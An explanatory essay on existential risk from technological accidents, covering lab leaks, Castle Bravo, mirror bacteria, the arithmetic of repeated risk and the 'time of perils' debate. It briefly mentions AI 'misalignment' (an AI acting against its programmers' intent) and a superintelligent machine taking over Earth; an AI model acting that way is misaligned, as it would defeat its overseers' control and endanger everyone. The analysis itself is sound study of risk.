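# Existential risk from technological accidents, and why safety must be repeated for centuries

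## What an existential accident is and how one could happen

An existential accident is an existential catastrophe that people unintentionally cause by using or testing a technology. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) called a risk existential if its bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but not existential by this definition, because humanity could eventually recover.

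*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) points out that a cause of extinction would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The paper concludes that many of the dangers researchers discuss could cause a global catastrophe but probably would not cause extinction on their own. Most industrial accidents, including the infamous ones, are far too limited to do this. The worry concerns a small class of technologies, some still hypothetical, for which one mistake might be enough.

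### Accident, misuse and structure

People who study technological risk usually separate accidents from misuse, where somebody wants the harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo misused technology when it tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks. A pathogen escaping from a laboratory that studies it is an accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for a third category, structural risk, which is harm that comes from the situation a technology creates, even when it works as intended and nobody abuses it. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to push states that thought they were defending themselves into a general war. Structural risk also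 includes slow neglect, as when people burned fossil fuels for many decades before they understood how this affected the climate.

The categories overlap in practice, because competition can cause accidents as well as being a separate source of harm. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Bostrom makes a similar point about nuclear technology. Engineers could in principle use it only for reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet, but rivalry between states produced large arsenals on hair-trigger alert, which created a risk of accidental war.

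An accident can still be someone's fault. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised the objection that much of the danger may lie in negligence, which is neither innocent nor intended. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. That usage seems more helpful, since carelessness is one of the main causes of accidents. Google DeepMind uses narrower categories. According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), it lists "misalignment", where an AI takes actions its programmers did not intend, separately from "mistakes", where an AI causes harm by accident. No person intends the harm in either case, so both are accidents in the broad sense.

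### Unexpected results and operator errors

An accident can happen in two ways. The first is an unexpected result, in which people use the technology as planned but it behaves in a way its makers did not foresee. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its scientists predicted 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, and the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, irradiating islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had assumed that only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes would react.

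In an operator error, the danger is known, but a person or organisation fails to follow or maintain the safeguards. At a Soviet military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours without one. Workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance checks. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives the official Soviet count of 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true number is still unknown.

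Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, make nearly the same distinction, between "unseen risk" and "accident risk", because the remedies differ. The main defence against a danger that nobody has noticed is to look for it, whereas people can guard against a known danger by designing systems that fail safely and then sticking to the routine.

The two can also combine. Suppose a laboratory alters a mild animal virus to make a livestock vaccine. The staff expect the change to weaken the virus, but it can now spread between people through the air, which none of their tests would show. Because the paperwork still describes the virus as mild, they keep it in a room with light precautions, where they have repeatedly postponed repairing a leaking door seal. The virus escapes through the leak. A sound seal would have kept it in the room, at least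 until somebody noticed what it could do, and the leak would hardly have mattered if the virus were as mild as the staff believed.

The failures in this story are also not independent. The wrong prediction determined the level of precaution and made the broken seal easier to tolerate. Somebody who multiplied separate estimates of the chance of a surprise and the chance of a bad seal would therefore underestimate the chance of both happening.

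Something like the first half of the story has happened. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans.

### Why power raises the stakes of one error

Power raises the stakes most simply by increasing the energy that an accident can release. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, estimates that the first atomic bomb was about a thousand times as destructive as earlier weapons, and that hydrogen bombs were about a thousand times as destructive again. The Castle Bravo test at Bikini is consistent with the second estimate, since its yield of 15 megatons was a little over 900 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. An error of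 a factor of two in the power of a stick of dynamite may kill someone, while at Bikini an error of the same factor amounted to about eight million tons of TNT.

An accident that only releases energy does limited damage. When a chemical plant explodes, the explosion ends once the material has burned, the damage falls off with distance, and help can come from the next town. The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk was limited in much the same way, because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. Most of the patients lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant that released it.

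In 1977, an H1N1 influenza strain that had vanished from circulation twenty years earlier appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Its genes were almost identical to those of samples from 1950, which suggests that it had been kept frozen in the meantime. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* gives a laboratory accident or an escape from a vaccine trial as the most likely explanations. The virus mostly infected young people, and their illness was mostly mild. But the size of the outbreak depended very little on how much virus escaped, because each infected person produced more of it. The same is true of anything that copies itself, so a single release can be enough for it to spread worldwide.

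The most alarming current example is a mirror bacterium, which does not exist yet. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks; a mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. Immune systems and microbial predators depend on molecules fitting together, so they might fail to stop it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and thought countermeasures very unlikely to reverse the spread. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one immunologist's view that the paper lacked a deeper discussion of how well immune systems and existing drugs could cope. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), only a few existing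 antibiotics would be of any use, and the ability to build such an organism is at least a decade away.

Bostrom thought that responsible engineers could make a species-destroying accident with microscopic self-copying robots extremely improbable, for instance by making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. He therefore ranked accidents with them below malicious use as a risk, but warned that military competition might prevent such care. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on such a chemical too, but Adamala and colleagues argue that it could still escape this safeguard, either through evolution, which would be an unexpected result, or through human error.

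Two further changes make any release harder to contain. First, travel, the food trade and city life now spread disease to much of the world's population far faster. Second, more people have access to dangerous technology. Nuclear weapons need rare uranium or plutonium, which governments can monitor, but advances in biology are reducing the money, skill and equipment needed for dangerous work. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that more groups might try to assemble mirror organisms as the parts get cheaper. Wider access raises the risk of accidents as well as terrorism, though writers on this subject tend to focus on terrorism. Every additional laboratory is another place where containment could fail, and the outcome may depend on the least careful one.

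Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a simple formula that shows what all this does to the odds. A danger leads to extinction only if it gets past three defences, so

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global in spite of the response, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Take some made-up numbers. If c is 1 in 100, and g and e are each 1 in 10, then p is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the thing that escapes copies itself faster than anyone can respond and reaches everywhere people live, so that g and e are both close to 1. The chance of extinction rises to nearly 1 in 100, and the laboratory is exactly as careful as it was before. Everything now rests on prevention.

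### Where trial and error fails

People have mostly learned to prevent accidents by having them. A boiler bursts, investigators find out why, and the next boilers have better valves. Bostrom argues that our attitudes and institutions for handling risk developed this way, through long experience with car accidents, epidemics, Bhopal and Chernobyl. These disasters killed many people, but humanity survived and could change its habits afterwards. With an existential catastrophe there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", because the first one would leave nobody to learn from it. Physicists already faced this problem before the first atomic test, which some of them worried might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom concludes that people must foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before any disaster has happened. The Future of Humanity Institute adds that any estimate of the probability involves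 some speculation, because there are no past cases to count.

Bostrom allows that people can learn something from milder versions of a disaster, as they use small meteor impacts to help estimate the odds of large ones, though he thinks most of the serious risks have no such precedent. How much people can learn from accidents seems to depend on how they happen. Operator errors range from minor to deadly. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 29 caused deaths, and a biologist who handles something far worse can learn from them how filters and people fail. This works only if the leaks are made public. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only thirteen years later. People learn less from unexpected results. Bomb designers learned about lithium from Castle Bravo, but very little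 about what the next untried material, or organism, would do. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest where the technology is new.

Even a well-understood danger has to be contained year after year. The standard measure of such a danger is the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Actuaries use the same idea when they estimate how likely a 70-year-old is to die before turning 71. The hazard rate may rise when another country acquires a dangerous technology, and fall when somebody invents a better safeguard. It can't be measured directly, so any figure for it is a judgement from the available evidence. A civilisation that keeps this kind of technology faces the risk every year, so its survival depends on keeping the chance of a fatal error low for as long as it has the technology.

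## The case that repeated risk ends in catastrophe

Suppose the chance of an existential accident in any one century is p. Humanity then has a chance of 1 − p of getting through that century. To get through two centuries it has to survive the first and then the second, so the chance is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and over n centuries it is

S = (1 − p)ⁿ

Humanity's chance of survival shrinks faster than most people expect when a risk is repeated. If the risk of existential catastrophe is 1% per century, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries, roughly the time since people began to farm. At 10% per century, it has a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 centuries, about as long as writing has existed. As a rule of thumb, if the risk per century is p, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/p centuries, which is about 70 centuries at 1% and 7 at 10%.

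The same formula gives a safety target. A civilisation that wants a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries has to keep the risk to about 0.01% per century, or one in a million per year. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century, about 100,000 times higher. Their estimates cover every cause, including war and terrorism, so the risk from accidents alone must be lower, but it would have to be far lower to meet the target.

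### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) used this arithmetic to argue about which risks anyone should take. They start from what insurers call a ruin problem, of which extinction is an example. A gambler who loses part of his money can win it back, but if he loses all of it he can't keep playing, however good his next hand would have been.

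Somebody who keeps accepting a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. If the risk is one in ten thousand each time, the chance of ruin passes 50% after about 6,900 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. But people usually judge each dangerous action on its own, and when the benefit is large, a risk that small looks reasonable every time. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

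They also argue from the size of the loss. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so by this measure its harm is infinite, and remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. No finite benefit can make up for it, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is of no use.

The argument from repetition seems right about policies, because anyone who adopts a rule for accepting risks has to count every time it will apply. But it doesn't make a risk that people run only once any bigger. The argument from infinite harm is weaker. If every chance of extinction is infinitely bad, a one in a billion chance is as bad as an even chance, and there is no reason to prefer the smaller one. Refusing a technology can also risk extinction, if the technology would have stopped a plague or an asteroid, and then both choices are infinitely bad.

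Taleb and colleagues avoid some of this by applying the rule only to harm that can spread across the whole world. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. They also treat some risks as practically zero because life has survived three billion years of natural variation. Human systems lack such a record, and tight connections between them can turn a local failure into a global one, as happened with the banks in 2008 after two decades of reassuring data. Applying the rule still requires somebody to judge which risks are genuine.

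### How fast the risk must fall

The risk need not stay the same from one century to the next. Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the risk in each century, given that humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving n centuries is

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asked when the probability of surviving forever can be above zero. A constant risk, however small, makes it zero. The risk has to fall towards zero fast enough for the cumulative risk, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, to be finite, where pₙ is the risk in period n.

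Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), S is at most e^(−total), which falls to zero as the total grows without limit. Conversely, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the separate chances. If the total is finite, the risks remaining after some point add up to less than 1, so from then on humanity has some chance of escaping all of them.

The table shows what happens when the risk starts at 10% in the first century and then follows different paths.

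| Risk in century n | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10%/n | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0 |
| 10%/n² | 85% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 10%, halved each century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

On the second path, the chance of survival still tends to zero, even though the risk falls to 5% in the second century, 1% in the tenth, and the safety target of 0.01% in the thousandth. This is because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. (The third and fourth terms together come to more than 1/2, and so do the next four, and the next eight.) Dividing by n² instead makes the total finite. Halving the risk each century does too, but the chance of survival ends up slightly lower. Although halving reduces the risk much faster in the long run, it leaves the risk in the second century at 5% rather than 2.5%.

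"Forever" is a strange standard, however, and can mislead. On the second path, the chance of survival takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ centuries to fall to 1%, and humanity would have a 19% chance of lasting a billion years. At a constant risk of 10% per century, the chance of survival falls to 1% in 44 centuries. For any span of time that people could care about, the total risk within that span is what matters, and a risk that falls too slowly to be safe forever may still be vastly better than one that doesn't fall.

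The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a hopeful calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and people cut it by a fifth each year, the chances for all time add up to only 5%. In *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989), Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues had already found that cutting the probability by the same proportion each year keeps the eventual probability below 1, whatever the starting probability.

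But the proportional reduction has to stay constant. In Garwin's calculation, the risk must be about 70,000 times smaller after fifty years, with each cut as large in proportion as the first. Avenhaus and colleagues found that war becomes certain again if the cuts themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, if the first cut is 20% and each later cut is half the size of the one before, the yearly risk never falls below about 65% of its starting level, so war is still certain in the long run.

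Eubanks uses an example to show how such a floor could arise. Someone keeps data on a hard drive that has an even chance of failing each year, adds one more drive every year, and restores any that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is also a small, constant chance each year that something destroys every drive at once, the chance of lasting forever is zero again, no matter how many drives there are. Separate refuges or settlements would protect humanity in the same way, but only against accidents that could not reach all of them.

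The risks from different technologies also add up. If biology contributes 1% per century and everything else another 1%, removing the biological risk only doubles humanity's expected lifetime, from about 50 centuries to about 100. Thorstad makes this point against people who calculate the value of reducing one danger as if the others did not exist. He also doubts that any generation can do much about the total risk across all future centuries. People can lower the risk in their own century and perhaps in a few nearby ones, but people a thousand centuries from now will have to keep it low themselves.

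### When many people can make the mistake

The risk in a given year depends partly on how many people are in a position to cause a catastrophe. The physician John Sotos put this into a simple model. If E people are able to end civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year, the chance that civilisation is still there after y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

This is the earlier formula with person-years in place of centuries. Setting C to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(EP) years.

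Sotos estimated E by counting the researchers in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found 179,765. For civilisation to have a median lifetime of 1,000 years, each researcher's chance of ending it in a given year would have to be about 4 in a billion. If that chance were one in a million, the median would be under four years. Sotos concluded that civilisation would probably last decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about how people behave. After 80 times the median lifetime, the chance of survival would have halved 80 times, leaving about one civilisation in 10²⁴.

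As far as anyone knows, none of those researchers could end civilisation today, so the count is a guess about how many people might have the skill once the technology matures. The end of civilisation would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. P also includes both deliberate and accidental triggers, such as a researcher releasing a pathogen out of hatred or forgetting to replace a filter. Even a perfect estimate of P would therefore not show how much of the danger comes from accidents, or whether to spend money on screening people or on better filters.

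*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) covers only deliberate attacks, so it has no direct bearing on accidents. The paradox is that intelligent life ought to be common in the universe, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. Cooper proposes that every species capable of space travel soon learns to engineer its own genetics, and then some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. This claim is stronger than Sotos's, because a single careful species would disprove it.

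Émile Torres, a philosopher, argued in *Error and Terror* that accidents may well be a greater danger than deliberate attacks. Few people want to destroy the world, but everyone who has the means could do it by mistake. Even a terrorist designing a disease to kill only the unvaccinated might accidentally release one that kills everyone. Torres imagines 10 billion people who each have a doomsday button on their phone that none of them wants to press. If each has a one in 100 million chance of pressing it by accident during the century, the expected number of presses is 100, and the world is almost certainly doomed. The risk remains high even if the technology is much less widespread. With only 500 buttons, if each owner has a 1% chance per decade of pressing theirs by accident, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is over 99%.

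Accidents aren't necessarily a bigger risk than deliberate attacks, even if far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would want to cause one. The risk from each group is its size multiplied by the chance that a member causes a catastrophe, and that chance is much higher for someone who is trying. Suppose each of 10 billion people has a button that would cause a catastrophe, and one in a million wants to press it and will. That makes 10,000 deliberate presses, and accidents would match them only if the average person's chance of pressing the button by mistake were also one in a million. Causing a catastrophe by accident is also usually harder than pressing a button by mistake. Making a pathogen takes many steps, and an attacker who fails at one can try again, whereas an accident requires all of them to go wrong unintentionally.

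The record in biology so far somewhat supports Torres. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture, cites a search that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which together killed 9 people. A single accident, the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, killed more than 60. But the lecture attributes the low death toll from attacks to the attackers' lack of capability, and warns that new biological tools may be removing that obstacle.

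### Unequal actors and unknown rates

Sotos's formula gives everyone the same P. Real laboratories differ, and for any given average risk, those differences make survival less likely. Take 100 laboratories with an average risk of 1% a year. If they are all alike, the chance that they all get through the year is 36.6%. If ten of them have a risk of 10% and the rest have none, the chance is 34.9%. If one is certain to fail and the rest have no risk, it is zero. The effect is tiny when every individual risk is tiny, but serious when a few actors are much more reckless than the others.

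Uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares has the opposite effect, raising the chance of long-term survival. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9% per century. The average is 10%, but the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about 48%, compared with 0.5% if p were known to be 10%. Humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving at the lower rate and almost none at the higher one, and the average of the two is about 48%. The effects differ because humanity has to survive all 100 laboratories but faces only one of the two possible rates.

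*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post that criticises Thorstad, makes a similar point about the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which implies a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The post describes the first figure as plausible and the second as much too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that the yearly figure is at least ten times too high, which would make the correct figure 0.01% or less. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%.

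There is a general formula for this, which Sozou worked out to explain why people and animals discount rewards that may never arrive. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, a known hazard rate λ gives survival of e^(−λt), while someone who is unsure of the rate should average that curve over all the rates it might be. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is exactly

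S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

With a mean rate of 10% per century, this gives a 17% chance of survival after 50 centuries and 1% after 1,000. If the rate were known to be 10%, the chance after 1,000 centuries would be practically zero. Even with an uncertain rate, the chance still approaches zero over time. Someone can consistently believe that humanity has some chance of lasting forever only if they give some probability to futures in which the cumulative risk is finite. The forum post suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and acknowledges that this is a subjective judgement.

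People may also be unsure how many dangers there are. Before the 1930s, as Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) point out in *Universal Doomsday*, no one could have imagined nuclear war. They consider threats that a civilisation faces once each. If the fraction of civilisations that survive a threat is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of surviving N independent threats is 1/2ᴺ, which is 12.5% for three and about 3% for five. If N is uncertain but averages three, one of their distributions gives a 40% chance, mostly because there might be no threats. They also argue that humanity's early place in history is evidence for many threats, which lowers the chance of survival again.

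The averages show that nobody is justified in being almost certain of catastrophe merely because their best guess at the yearly risk implies it over thousands of years. But if the true rate is 19.9% per century, not knowing it makes humanity no safer.

### Learning and defences

Some critics object that the years, unlike coin flips, are not independent. The Strategist points out that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962. This is a fair objection to assuming a constant p, and to forecasts such as C. P. Snow's in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty. It doesn't affect the calculation with changing risks, since each pₙ is already the risk given everything that happened before.

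This objection may also be weaker for accidents. The article allows that a purely accidental war might fit the coin-flip model, though it calls such wars rare. Leaders became more careful after the Cuban Missile Crisis because they had all seen the danger and survived it. A new virus might give no such warning if it spread before anyone noticed.

Dependence between failures can lower or raise the risk. If 1,000 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a release this year, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one release is 63%. If a single shared cause would make them all fail together, the chance is only 0.1%. Dependence between safeguards, however, raises the risk. Suppose a sealed room fails to hold the virus one time in 100, and health officials fail to stop an escaped virus one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the virus gets past both one time in 10,000.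 If both safeguards rely on the same wrong belief about what the virus can do, it could get past both one time in 100.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, gives a way to calculate how good the defences must be. If an event that could start a disaster happens once every ten years, and the designers accept a one in 10,000 chance of harm from it per year, then at most one such event in 1,000 may get past the defences. For the target of 0.01% per century, the limit is one in 100,000. The paper adds that even a prototype that runs well for 10 or 20 years could not, by itself, prove that a settlement will be safe for a century.

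Defences also have to keep improving. A defence that stops 99% of releases makes the expected time to catastrophe 100 times longer, but the remaining risk is still constant. The number of people who could cause the catastrophe may also be growing. If that number, E in Sotos's formula, doubled every 20 years, it would cut a civilisation's median lifetime from 1,000 years to about 100. Defences would have to halve the share of disasters they let through every 20 years just to hold the yearly risk steady, and improve faster than that to reduce it.

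## The case that the danger is temporary

Many people who think existential risk is high today believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If they are right, humanity only has to get through a few dangerous centuries, and the total risk over time is much lower than it would be if every later century were just as dangerous.

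The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined the same story on many planets in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). A species discovers the laws of nature and gains the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through the time of perils, while others perish. Sagan supported this with examples of dangers that people discovered late. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators, in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered until 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists understood the global effects of a nuclear war only in 1983. He thought there were probably other dangers of our own making that nobody had noticed yet.

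The philosopher Derek Parfit (2011) wrote in *On what matters* that we live "during the hinge of history". He thought humanity would get through this "most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely for a few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, traces the idea to a remark Parfit made in 1984. In a later volume, Parfit (2017) added that our descendants could end these risks by spreading through the galaxy.

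The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. In *The precipice* (2020), he blames the gap between humanity's power, which has grown enormously, and its wisdom, which has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He calls this situation unsustainable in a passage reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*. Over the next few centuries, he writes, humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future.

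"Unsustainable" is literally correct, because at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 centuries. A period of such high risk is therefore almost certain to be short, but it can end in either catastrophe or safety. Sagan, Parfit and Ord all make safety conditional on what people do, and their case requires some reason for the risk to fall in time.

### Existential security

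Ord calls the safe condition existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects the main passages from his book, explains that he divides the work into two tasks. The first is to preserve humanity's potential by dealing with the dangers of the next few decades, and the second is to protect it by building safeguards that will also work against later dangers. He considers zero risk impossible and instead proposes a "risk budget" for humanity's entire future, in which no generation can replace what an earlier one has used.

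Ord's example starts with a risk of 1% per century. If the risk stayed there, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk is instead a tenth lower than the one before (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks for all time add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90.5%. Garwin's calculation for nuclear war follows the same pattern. But if the risk starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the chance of surviving forever is only about 12%. Ord's plan therefore needs a large, fast reduction before the slow decline begins.

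The forum post adds that the risk would not have to keep falling forever if it became low enough. At a constant 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

Ord thinks that keeping the risk falling for thousands of years may be easier than it looks. Some work, such as learning how catastrophes happen or founding institutions to watch for them, lowers the risk in many centuries at once, so the risk could keep falling even if effort stayed constant. Humanity may also stop encountering new dangers, for example if there are no more technologies left to invent.

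How much a technological ceiling would help depends on the kind of accident. An unexpected result is mostly a transition risk, which comes from developing or first trying a technology, so a ceiling would eventually end these accidents. If the first atomic test had been going to ignite the atmosphere, it would have done so in 1945, and repeating the same test would have added almost no further risk of that kind. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this point about superintelligent AI: if it is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, the danger may not return. Operator error is mostly a state risk, which comes from possessing a technology and lasts as long as people keep it. A laboratory can leak a stored virus in its five hundredth year as easily as in its first, so accidents of this kind could continue after the ceiling is reached.

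### Wisdom and institutions

Since Sagan and Ord blame the danger on a lack of wisdom, their main hope is that wisdom will catch up. Sagan warned that a species that accumulates "only power and not wisdom" will destroy itself, and he expected the humans who reach other stars to be more farseeing and prudent than we are. His expectation is partly an argument from selection, since reckless species would not last long enough to get there. We can't infer from this description of the survivors how likely we are to be among them.

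Ord treats humanity as a single, very young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if individual people changed very little. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk by the huge factor they need. He argues that if humanity united, a country with 5% of the world's population would be acting for only 20 times as many people, so its reasons to reduce existential risk would grow at most twentyfold. Citizens' assemblies or commissioners who speak for future generations might make governments more patient, but Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

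His limit of twenty seems too strict because it measures only how much more a united humanity would care about safety, and rivalry also causes accidents directly. States keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert because of one another, and Uber's engineers turned off an emergency brake partly because of their competitors. Unity would remove some of these reasons to take risks, though nobody knows how much that would lower the total risk.

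Institutions have also had successes. Sagan points out that a worldwide ban on CFCs was taking effect fifteen years after scientists discovered the harm to the ozone layer, and that people have often made lasting social changes that nearly everyone had thought impossible. The ozone case is encouraging because the harm was unexpected. But the damage built up slowly, and people had about forty years to notice it. They might have much less time to notice an escaped mirror bacterium.

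### Defensive technology

Engineers could also lower the risk directly, with filters that fail safely, monitors that detect an outbreak within days, or vaccines that are ready before a disease spreads. But some defences are themselves dangerous. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection. Stockpiled food would help people survive an impact, but full protection requires a way to push large asteroids off course, and anyone who can do that may also be able to push one towards Earth. Thorstad says that Ord and others who worry about existential risk think even researching deflection would be a bad idea. Ord puts the risk from all natural causes combined at only about one in 10,000 this century. A deflection system that added that much risk of accident or attack would cancel its whole benefit, even if it stopped every asteroid.

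The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 may have escaped from a vaccine trial, in which case an attempt to protect people caused a pandemic. But an air filter has no comparable way of starting one. Asteroid deflection shows that a defence can backfire, but not that most defences would.

### Settlement beyond Earth

Sagan's most concrete proposal was to establish self-sufficient communities on many worlds. These would protect the species from a catastrophe on any one of them, even one that nobody had foreseen. He thought the first steps would cost less than doubling the space budgets of the time.

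Eubanks' calculation about hard drives shows how this could work. Treat each settlement as a copy of humanity that fails with probability q in each period, independently of the others. Humanity starts with one copy, adds one per period, and replaces any that fail. In period n it ends only if all n copies fail at once, which has probability qⁿ. The chance of surviving forever is therefore

P = (1 − q) × (1 − q²) × (1 − q³) × …

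If q is 0.1, this is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, or about 89%. Adding one copy per period is enough, even if no single copy ever becomes safer, because each extra copy makes it ten times less likely that all of them fail together. Almost all the risk comes in the first period, when there is only one copy, and humanity is still in that period.

As with the hard drives, making more copies doesn't protect against a single cause that destroys them all. If the chance s of this happening is a constant 0.1% per period, the chance of survival is about 33% after 1,000 periods and 0.004% after 10,000, however many copies there are by then.

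Thorstad argues that the most serious risks are shared in this way. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of the total risk. He finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over Earth and then fail against a few colonists on Mars, or that a pandemic could kill everyone on Earth without anyone carrying it to the other planets.

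He may be right about machines, but the pandemic example is weaker when the release is accidental. A voyage to Mars takes months, so symptoms of a fast-acting disease would appear on the way, and nobody would be trying to deliver it. A disease with a long symptom-free phase could still reach the settlement. Even partial protection would help. If an accident that kills everyone on Earth also reaches Mars nine times out of ten, a self-sufficient settlement there cuts the risk of extinction from it by a tenth. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum post that defends settlement against Thorstad, notes that our species, like others, seems more likely to survive if it is widely distributed.

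Greater distances would help more. Thorstad cites the astronomer Ćirković, who points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe in another star system. But such a civilisation is many millennia away, which is too late to make the time of perils short.

Space settlement could also increase the danger. According to The Space Review, Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* puts settlement in the same category as nuclear war and concludes that people should not attempt it for at least several centuries, if ever. In terms of Sotos's model, every new settlement adds people who could make a fatal mistake. If a mistake in one settlement could destroy all the others, s would grow with the number of settlements.

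### Safeguards that outlive their makers

Eubanks distinguishes between surviving by being many and surviving by being smart. Until humanity has independent settlements, it has to rely on being smart, which means predicting and avoiding dangers with no other settlement to survive if it fails. For accidents, this takes prohibitions, people with the skill to apply them, and enough vigilance to keep applying them after decades without an accident. Each generation has to pass these on to the next, because people can't easily unlearn how to make a dangerous organism. Thorstad describes reducing existential risk as an intergenerational coordination problem. A generation that makes sacrifices for safety has to trust later generations to do the same.

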